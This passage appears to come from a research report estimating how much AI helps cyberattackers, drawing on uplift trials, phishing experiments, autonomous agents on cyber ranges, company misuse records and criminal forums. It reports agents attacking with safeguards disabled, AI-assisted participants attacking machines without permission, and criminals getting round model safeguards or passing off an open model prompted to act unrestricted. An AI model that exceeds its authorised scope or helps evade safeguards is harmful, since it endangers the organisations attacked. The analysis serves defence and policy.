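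All 40 participants got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. Beyond it, 13 of the 20 people with AI (65%) compromised something on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without (15%). A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a 95% interval of 24 to 76 percentage points for this 50-point difference, so there is a clear effect, but its size is uncertain. The formula for the probability of necessity implies that AI was needed for at least 77% of the successes in the AI group, or about 10 of the 13.

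Yu and colleagues also scored every weakness that participants demonstrated. People with AI averaged 66 points and those without averaged 27, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the highest score, 158, went to someone without AI.

There are several possible reasons why this trial found so much more than RAND's:

- The AI could run tools itself, whereas RAND's participants had to act on a chatbot's advice.
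- The model was about a year newer and refused less.
- The participants had experience of penetration testing.
- Getting from the outer network to the internal one was hard for most people but not impossible, so there was room for AI to make a difference.

The two trials differ in all of these ways at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. The last reason may matter more than it seems. The uplift appeared on tasks between two extremes: everyone got into the outer network, which left AI nothing to improve, and the chatbots of 2025 gave almost no help with the chains that nearly everyone failed.

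Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person. It scored 76 points, more than the average for either group, but got no further than the outer network. People working with AI got further than the agent did in this run, and further than most people without AI.

AI also led participants to attack things without permission. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. The group with AI took 505 such actions in total, most of them by four people, while the group without AI took 8. A criminal doesn't care about permission, but probing so many machines could alert a defender, and a trial in which nobody is watching the network doesn't account for that risk.

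### Who benefits most?

RAND's estimates suggest that novices gain more from AI than skilled people do, but evidence from a large hacking contest suggests the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI-assisted teams completed significantly more challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams made sizeable productivity gains with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

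Help Net Security calls the results perhaps the largest "controlled dataset" of its kind, but the teams decided for themselves whether to enter with AI. Teams that set up an agent may have been keener or better prepared, which would explain part of their advantage. In another contest, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), everyone who joined the study received an AI assistant. This is useful for studying how people work with AI, but there was no group without AI for comparison.

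AI companies have run few trials that would help measure how much AI adds to cyberattacks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for human uplift trials by seven leading developers and listed only one, an Anthropic trial on bioweapons with 8 to 10 people in each group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists more Anthropic trials, including one with 30 experts and one with 8 participants in a laboratory, but these also concern weapons of mass destruction, not hacking.

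The institute listed none for Meta, although Meta had tested a year earlier whether its Llama 3 405B model helped with hacking. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. Each spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, but everyone used the AI second, so an hour's practice could make it look better or tiredness could make it look worse.

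Hacking trials could use a better version of this design, from *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether AI helps people fix vulnerabilities. Each participant fixes two programs with AI and two without, and every program is given to some participants with AI and to others without it. Participants have the same web access in both conditions.

### Phishing experiments

In phishing experiments, the researchers themselves play the attacker. They send different emails to different groups and count how many people click a link. Two of these experiments compared AI with people who wrote personalised emails by hand. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 people. The results first appeared in a 2024 preprint, so they describe older models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized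 Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control or generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Personalised by a person | 54% | 24.2% |

In the smaller study, AI did exactly as well as human experts, but with about 25 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points either way. The larger study is better evidence that people still outperformed AI, at least the models it used. These were openly available, ran on the researchers' own machines, and found information by searching for each person's email address.

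The uplift depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. For someone who would have sent generic emails, AI raises the click rate by about 6 percentage points. For someone who would have written each email by hand, it lowers the rate by 14 points but saves a lot of work. Czybik and colleagues found public information about 3,310 of their targets and estimated that AI could write to all of them for $150. At the rates in the table, generic emails to these targets would get about 129 clicks and AI-written ones 331. Emails written by hand would get about 800 clicks but take 1,100 hours, assuming 20 minutes each.

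Generic emails written by AI did no better than generic emails written by people. So the advantage came from personalisation, which AI makes easy, rather than from better prose. The size of the advantage is less certain than the click rates suggest. Czybik and colleagues report a ratio of 2.74, but the two rates in the table give about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives 2.4.

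Other studies ask people to rate emails instead of trying to deceive them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, and another gave real phishing emails 3.77. However, the group that saw the AI emails scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing, which might explain some of the difference. People who know they are judging emails are also more alert than people going through their inbox. For this reason, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which asks people what they would do with an AI-written email, separates their answers from behaviour in the field.

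An attacker needs more than a click on a phishing link to cause a breach. The victim may not enter a password, and the password may not work without a second proof of identity. An AI model that doubles the number of clicks could double the number of breaches at a firm that relies on passwords alone but have almost no effect at a firm with strong authentication.

### Crossing AI with the strength of defences

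None of these trials directly compares how much AI helps attackers against a weak target with how much it helps them against a strong one. That comparison requires a crossed design, in which researchers randomly assign both the attacker's access to AI and the state of the target's defences. The weak and hardened targets should be identical networks, except that the hardened one has current patches, strong authentication, limited privileges and closed management ports. The following success rates are invented.

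| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Hardened defences | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

A trial like RAND's provides only one row of this table. The second row shows that hardening lowers the success rate by 26 percentage points when attackers lack AI and by 38 when they have it. The 12-point difference is the interaction. A crossed trial would measure it, whereas earlier sections could only calculate it from assumptions.

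To detect a 12-point interaction with 80% power, it would also need about 320 people in each of the four groups, or 1,280 in all, compared with about 220 for the top row alone. Few volunteers have the necessary skills, so researchers would have to collect more data from each one. They could have everyone attack both a weak network and a hardened one, in random order, and score each stage of the attack instead of only the final result.

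Existing experiments include parts of this design. RAND's three chains vary in difficulty, but they are different attacks, so a harder chain does not represent the same firm with better defences. Researchers have also tested professional attackers on networks with and without decoys, but did not compare attackers who had AI with attackers who didn't. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) included live defenders. It set AI agents against each other in 23 contests, with each side attacking and patching at the same time. The most common result was a draw in which neither side captured anything, and the agents were better at finding and patching vulnerabilities than at breaking in. But both sides used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the contests can't show how either would have done without AI.

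A full experiment would also vary the defenders' access to AI, which some evidence suggests helps them. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled study with 58 participants in which people working with AI raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions.

Even a perfect crossed trial could not show how many people carry out attacks in the real world, or how often, because the researchers control both within the trial by recruiting the attackers, giving each one a target and telling them when to stop. In the earlier worked example, where AI raised only the number of attempts, a trial would have found no uplift. A few results hint that AI could have such effects. RAND's onboarding uplift may mean that AI keeps beginners from giving up, and in Yu and colleagues' trial the people with AI compromised an average of 5.7 machines in eight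 hours, compared with 2.6 for those without. But all of these people had already agreed to attack something. Researchers cannot ethically assign targets to people who have never committed a crime to test whether AI would persuade them to start.

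## Tests of AI agents attacking simulated networks alone

Human trials measure how much AI helps a person. To find out how far an AI agent gets on its own, researchers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attacks and defences. They give the agent a goal, a starting point and a budget, and record how much of the attack it completes.

A range test has no control group, so researchers have to compare the result with how long a human team would take, what that team would cost, or how an earlier model did on the same network. The human comparison comes closer to measuring AI uplift, since hiring people is often an attacker's next best option. It is also less reliable, because the human time is often an estimate.

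For shorter hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute calculates a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the newer rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one, and the next models did even better.

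Running the same model repeatedly is also different from testing more participants. If a model beats a network 12 times out of 12, its true success rate on that network is probably above 78%. But every run has the same attacker and target, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how the model would do on other networks.

### A weakly defended network

The Last Ones, the institute's best-known range, simulates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, in 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish.

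In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and the institute expected it to get further with a larger budget. The three-in-ten result therefore depends partly on the budget.

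The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control range, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because the original version had got stuck there.

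*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reported that by August this kind of attack was no longer limited to a small group of closed models. If so, the uplift from any single model against a weak network is probably small.

### A hardened network

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers worked out likely attacks and built defences against them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

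The designers of The Last Ones built in a route for an attacker to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, in order to test whether a model could discover one by itself, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised a simulated network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

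Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions:

- The safeguards that normally make the models refuse hacking requests were off.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
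- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The first three conditions made the attack easier than it would be for a criminal using the public product against a real firm. Because of the extra access, the runs are evidence about what happens after initial access, not about getting in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

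The lack of internet access probably made the attack harder, but it also makes the result more trustworthy because the agent couldn't look up solutions. In a different test, on a commercial training range, an agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags (hidden strings that prove a system has been entered). The researchers excluded five of those captures because the agent had found published solutions online.

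The network's small size could have helped or hurt the models, since a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities. That is a fair description of their abilities, but they might do worse against a company with a security team.

OpenAI had already given both models its top risk rating for hacking, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems by itself, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence on the broad-goal criterion but much weaker evidence on real critical systems.

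### The cost of a simulated compromise

| Model | Network | Successes | Cost per success | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weak) | 3 of 10 | $8,000 to $42,000, estimated by Hutchins | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (hardened) | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy (hardened) | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) | 15.4 hours |

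Marcus Hutchins estimated the first cost in his MalwareTech article, assuming that every attempt used the full budget of 100 million tokens. His range is wide because text the model writes costs more than text it reads. His estimate is probably too high, both because of that assumption and because an agent normally reads far more than it writes, which points to the low end of his range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is nearly 50 times lower than his lowest figure and 250 times lower than his highest. Its cheapest run cost about $50. These ratios don't reflect falling prices alone, because the networks, models and companies all differ and one figure is an outsider's estimate. But Zero Energy was the harder network, so the difference in networks probably makes the fall in prices look smaller than it was.

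The two Astra models attacked the same network and each cost between $10 and $11 an hour to run, so one was cheaper overall almost entirely because it finished sooner.

Hutchins said in effect that anyone who could afford Mythos Preview could hire several human operators instead. Suppose a capable operator charges $50 an hour (an invented rate). In April, even the low estimate of $8,000 would have bought 160 hours of work, for an attack that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. In December, $168 would have bought less than three and a half hours, for a harder attack. Unless a human could take over Zero Energy in that time, the price comparison now favours AI. Under the profit rule described earlier, the lower price also makes smaller victims worth attacking.

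However, the $168 covers only the use of the model, and criminals can't simply buy the version the institute tested. OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security users. An attacker would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards or vetting, or use a less capable model without safeguards, and any of these would add to the cost.

The December result also weakens Hutchins's point that the best offensive AI often failed on an insecure, undefended network, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI "just automates existing and well-documented attack techniques". According to Thesis9, the institute saw the Astra models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. As Hutchins says, an attacker facing an ordinary weak network can still use a script or buy access from a broker. Those methods are less useful against a network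 with no known way in, so AI may add more to an attacker's chance of success there than against easy targets.

What the test doesn't touch is his claim that few criminals have adopted AI.

### Hardened and actively defended networks

Hardening reduces a network's weaknesses before an attack. Active defence means that people or software notice an attack under way and respond, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a stolen password. A company can have either without the other. Zero Energy was hardened, but only its automated controls defended it during the attack.

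Both Astra models took hours, perhaps partly because of hardening. Even the fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team that noticed the attack and acted within an hour could have interrupted it. The teams Hutchins describes, which can take days to get from the first alert to a finished repair, would have been too slow to stop either the fastest run or the median one.

It is unknown whether a security team would have noticed the models on Zero Energy. They had no such team to avoid, so their behaviour shows little about how well they could evade detection. A separate measurement suggests that stealth has not improved as fast as other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for Sol.

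Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, although it beat Zero Energy in every completed run. These results may be compatible, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and Zero Energy gave the model a head start. Claims about whether AI can beat hardened networks are of little use unless they list the defences in place.

Other tests have added some defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges published in June, AI systems completed part of the attacks and altered malicious code so that it got past the security software on individual machines. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran models against a defended network built on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. It scored them on actions confirmed by traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, which guards against models overstating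 their success. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

### Adding live defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested active defence most directly, by running the same AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour per session. The defenders knew the network's layout and had administrators' passwords, as a real security team would.

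| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker went through another machine with the same flaw, but guarding every machine stopped the attack completely. One Opus 4.6 agent defending the whole network cost less than $3 per session.

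These zeros overstate the defenders' success. On the larger network, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, so the company's own staff and customers could not have used them either. The test did not penalise the defenders for this, although it is close to unplugging the servers, which would stop most intrusions at a real firm.

The defenders also won mainly by hardening the machines rather than by chasing an intruder. On the smaller network, the defending agent that controlled all the machines secured them within 3 minutes, while an attacker facing no defender took 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The experiment is therefore better evidence for fast, complete hardening than for detection and response.

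Defenders had mixed results on two professional training ranges, where they started 30 minutes before the attacker. On a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network, the defender reduced the number of machines taken by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed, but the attacker still got in. A smaller model defending the same company network detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. This supports Hutchins's view that faster detection helps little if nobody finishes the repair.

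Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55% across the scenarios. Those figures leave out the agents guarding a single machine, against which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. The results also seem to come from one session per set-up, so a difference of one or two flags means little. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the professional ranges, and others for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model. Opus 4.6 is also much weaker than the models that beat Zero Energy.

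### Separating the AI from the weakness

On the same Zero Energy network, the success rate was zero with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with the Astra models. The better model was necessary for the compromise under those conditions, so this is efficacy uplift of newer AI over older AI.

This result does not yet show uplift over an attacker without AI. The network must have had weaknesses, since the models got in. If a skilled human could also have exploited them, they were baseline insecurity and AI made the attack easier, but if not, AI made a new attack possible. The expert design review suggests that the weaknesses were not obvious, but such a review could miss weaknesses that someone would find by attacking the finished network for a week. Some press coverage compared the models' five hours with the five months people had taken, but Thesis9 points out that those people were building the range,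 not attacking it.

GPT-5.5 sometimes completed the weak network, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, never completed the hardened one. Good routine defences may have been enough against AI of that level, but they were not enough against the Astra models when those had a foothold and nobody was responding. Hardening that stops an older model can fail against a newer one, so a firm can become easier to breach even if its defences have not changed.

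That comparison mixes two networks and several models. A crossed design like the one described for human trials would separate the causes. The attackers would be old models, new models and human professionals, and a security team would be on duty in half the runs. The most useful addition would be a team of professionals attacking Zero Energy, because their results would show whether people could already find the weaknesses that the models found.

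## What AI company records and criminal forums show

Trials and range tests measure what AI could do for an attacker, but not how many attackers use it or what they use it for. AI companies can see some of this by checking what customers ask their models to do, and researchers can read forums where criminals discuss their tools. Both sources cover real attackers, unlike the experiments, but neither includes a matched group of attackers working without AI.

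### Anthropic's banned accounts

The most detailed company study, by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or Anthropic's investigators had identified these accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned in that period because there was too little detail about what the user was doing.

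Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques involved to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. An observation shows that the user asked Claude for help with a technique or had Claude carry it out, but not that the technique worked or even that there was a victim.

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
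|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI before they are inside a network. The high figure for collecting data doesn't necessarily contradict this, since much of it could be collection code that users wrote in advance. The low figure for lateral movement is harder to interpret, because someone who gets a script from Claude can run it inside a victim's network without telling Claude. Anthropic would then know only that Claude had written the script. Since 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, a programming tool, it isn't surprising that most of them were writing code.

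Between the first and second halves of the year, attempts to find out which accounts exist on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The full study calls the change subtle and notes that the concentration on early stages stayed stable all year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, overstates the change by presenting it as a shift from getting into systems to working inside them.

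### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted.

Security analysts more often multiply, defining risk as threat × vulnerability × impact. If any of these is zero, the risk is zero, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that investigators would still notice incomplete cases, such as an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Suppose each part were scored out of 10 (an invented scale) and this user got 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 9 for potential harm. Multiplying the scores gives zero, but adding them gives 18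 out of 30.

Adding up the score this way is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first. But the total can't be used to estimate how many attacks AI caused, because an account can score highly without having attacked anyone. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score differs from AI uplift in two other ways. It leaves out the usual formula's term for vulnerability, which is close to baseline insecurity. It also reflects how much a model contributes to an attack, which can be a lot even when the uplift is close to zero, such as when Claude writes malware that the user could have downloaded for free.

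In the study, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If attackers' behaviour had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce this rise. That would be a big improvement for six months, so detection is probably not the whole explanation. But a more sensitive detector could also give the same behaviour a higher score. Verizon, which analysed an earlier version of the data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind Anthropic's ratings.

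Most of the increase seems to have been from low to medium. In Verizon's version, fewer than 1% of accounts, or at most seven people, had a high or critical rating, although Anthropic may have changed the rating formula since. A rise in the *share* of riskier accounts can't establish Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

The study also doesn't show who benefits most. The least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for unskilled attackers. But a novice may ask about many techniques because none of them is working. In RAND's trial, nearly all the people who had AI help on the harder attack chains still failed. The selection of accounts could also hide a difference between skill levels, because a novice who asked two questions and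 gave up would probably not have left enough detail to be included. The novices in the study may therefore be unusually persistent.

### Did attackers use AI for anything rare?

Verizon examined 793 of the banned accounts, from March 2025 to February 2026, to see whether AI was giving attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked. For each technique that users sought help with, it counted the programs in MITRE's catalogue of malware and hacking tools that already use it. The median was 55. Under 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with at most one such program.

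These figures count uses, so common techniques weigh more heavily than rare ones. This works for describing what attackers usually do with AI, but it can hide a few unusual cases.

Rarity is a useful proxy for new capability because it indicates what the attacker could have done without AI. An attacker without AI can probably get hold of a program that disguises files in a certain way if dozens already exist. But if no known program does it, the attacker would have to work out the method alone, and might not have managed that without AI.

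The proxy is rough, though. A program can be in the catalogue because researchers caught a government using it, and a teenager may not be able to get a copy. Security software may recognise all 55 existing programs but miss a new one written by Claude, so AI could raise the chance of success even with a very common technique. Conversely, some techniques are rare because they aren't much use. Verizon also points out that every observation had to fit an existing ATT&CK category, so "rare" means uncommon within the catalogue, and a completely new technique would not show up as new.

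The rarity measure leaves out speed, volume and the chaining of steps. Suppose an attacker needs a week to use ten common techniques against one firm by hand, and an agent can use the same ten against 50 firms in a day. The attacker can now reach 350 firms a week instead of one, but the rarity measure is unchanged. Guru and colleagues found a similar problem with counting techniques. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score but used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in using an agent to link the steps together, and ATT&CK has no category for that.

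OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Verizon described Anthropic's users in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an interest in reaching that conclusion about their own products, but Verizon's count supports it without depending on a company's judgement of what is new.

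The bigger problem is that these findings describe attackers using the models of 2025 and early 2026, before the Astra models built their own tools on the Zero Energy range. Even the newer cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which run to August 2026, involve the company's less capable models, except for one case that concerned copying a model's abilities, not hacking. Attackers with stronger models may well use rarer techniques.

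### What criminals tell each other

An AI company's records show what users asked for, and criminal forum threads may show whether those users found the answers useful. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied such threads to see which of two futures was closer. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents would do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots would help more people write code but leave the business of cybercrime largely unchanged.

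The researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen from across the topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had picked out as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking.

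Combining methods was important. About 80% of the threads that the AI model selected were relevant, but its more detailed labels were almost always wrong. For example, it labelled 106 threads as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and an analyst who trusted the labels might have reported 106 cases of uplift. The random samples also included common uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection.

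Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI up to the end of 2025. Forum members who could already program said AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary coding and often in their legal jobs. Beginners couldn't spot or fix its mistakes and did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of AI agents doing routine criminal work, such as managing servers or moving money. AI had caught on mainly in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which already relied on automation.

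Their explanation is similar to Marcus Hutchins's: most cybercriminals reuse other people's code, so being unable to write it rarely held them back. They also credit the safeguards on mainstream models. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting around these safeguards usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to slower, less capable open models that they could run on their own machines.

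Hughes and colleagues argue partly from what forum members did not write. They reason that if AI had worked well for hacking, members would have started selling tools and sharing tutorials, as they had with earlier innovations. This is a fair inference about most members. But they interpret silence about AI-written articles differently. Threads on that subject declined after an early peak, and the researchers suggest this was because the methods had started to work. One member they quote, writing about AI-generated influencers, says the few people who succeed would never want to attract attention. The lack of hacking tutorials is therefore weak evidence about the most successful criminals.

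In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the researchers also warn of a more immediate danger from companies that adopt poorly secured AI agents or release insecure AI-written software. Attackers could exploit these weaknesses without using AI, so the resulting breaches would count as baseline insecurity rather than AI uplift, even though AI had helped cause them.

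### Forum evidence from 2026

Hughes and colleagues' data stop in December 2025. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that offers on the forums to hire or partner with AI specialists have increased since 1 January 2026. People who had recruited programmers and social engineers were now advertising for "prompt engineers", who specialise in getting useful work out of AI models.

An offer of paid work is better evidence than idle talk, because the person making it expects something for the money. But Sophos describes examples without counting them, and an advertisement doesn't show that anyone was hired. The demand for specialists also fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI is most useful to skilled people. If anyone could use AI to run an attack, there would be little reason to pay an expert.

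Sophos also found malware writers worrying that AI would take their work. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, compares this fear to that of employees in legitimate jobs. The fear suggests that these malware writers see AI as real competition for the services they sell.

By October, there was at least one product of the kind Hughes and colleagues had looked for and not found. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the security company Bitsight about an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service, so someone else pays for the model. Bitsight also found that talk about AI agents had risen by 67%. News coverage could account for some of that rise, since forum members also discuss the headlines.

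Sellers' claims need particular caution. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked code of a "hacker AI" service and found an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. The service mostly summarised public security articles, and the network scanning and self-modifying viruses it advertised did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Counting advertisements or registrations would have greatly overestimated what the service added to attacks.

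The same research, however, estimates that the best open models now perform about as well as closed systems on cyber tasks. If so, the safeguards that frustrated forum members in 2024 and 2025 are now less of an obstacle.

Another study from November suggests that criminals still talk about AI mainly in connection with preparation. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the discussions of a fraud community on the forum Dread into six stages. The execution and extraction stages, in which fraudsters carry out the crime and take the money, contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in the execution stage 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the extraction stage after 27 months. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

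This resembles the pattern in Anthropic's accounts, and agreement between two such different sources is somewhat reassuring. But both could be wrong in the same way, because people mostly ask questions and swap methods before an attack, and have less reason to do either once they are taking the money.

### Who is missing from the records

| Source | Attackers included | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
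| Banned accounts | One company's users whom it caught and could describe in detail | Users it didn't catch, users of other companies' models, people running open models themselves |
| Companies' case reports | The most notable or novel cases | Ordinary misuse |
| Open forums | People who discuss their methods in public | Invitation-only groups, most government hackers, criminals who keep quiet |

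The gaps in the company records probably bias them in both directions. Careful attackers are harder to catch, so banned accounts may make AI-using attackers look less capable than they are. Case reports may instead overstate attackers' abilities. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical misuse, so they are not a representative sample of what attackers do.

One attacker may also appear in several companies' records, or under the wrong name. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Someone who asked Claude only for malware could have asked another model about lateral movement, and neither company would know about the whole attack. When criminals use stolen API keys, their requests appear under a legitimate customer's account.

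Forum members also have reasons to misrepresent their experience. Sellers exaggerate, and skilled members may play down AI because their reputation depends on working without it. Hughes and colleagues found experienced members mocking attempts to write malware with AI, which might discourage others from reporting success.

The most serious gap for measuring uplift is that there is no matched group of attackers who didn't use AI. Everyone in Anthropic's records used AI, so the records can't show even what share of attackers use it, let alone how many would have succeeded with other tools.

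### Linking company records to breaches

Verizon has made a rough comparison between Anthropic's data on what attackers asked AI for and its own data on breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access in Anthropic's data, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%. Yet phishing's share of entry routes in Verizon's data has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing attacks on organisations more successful.

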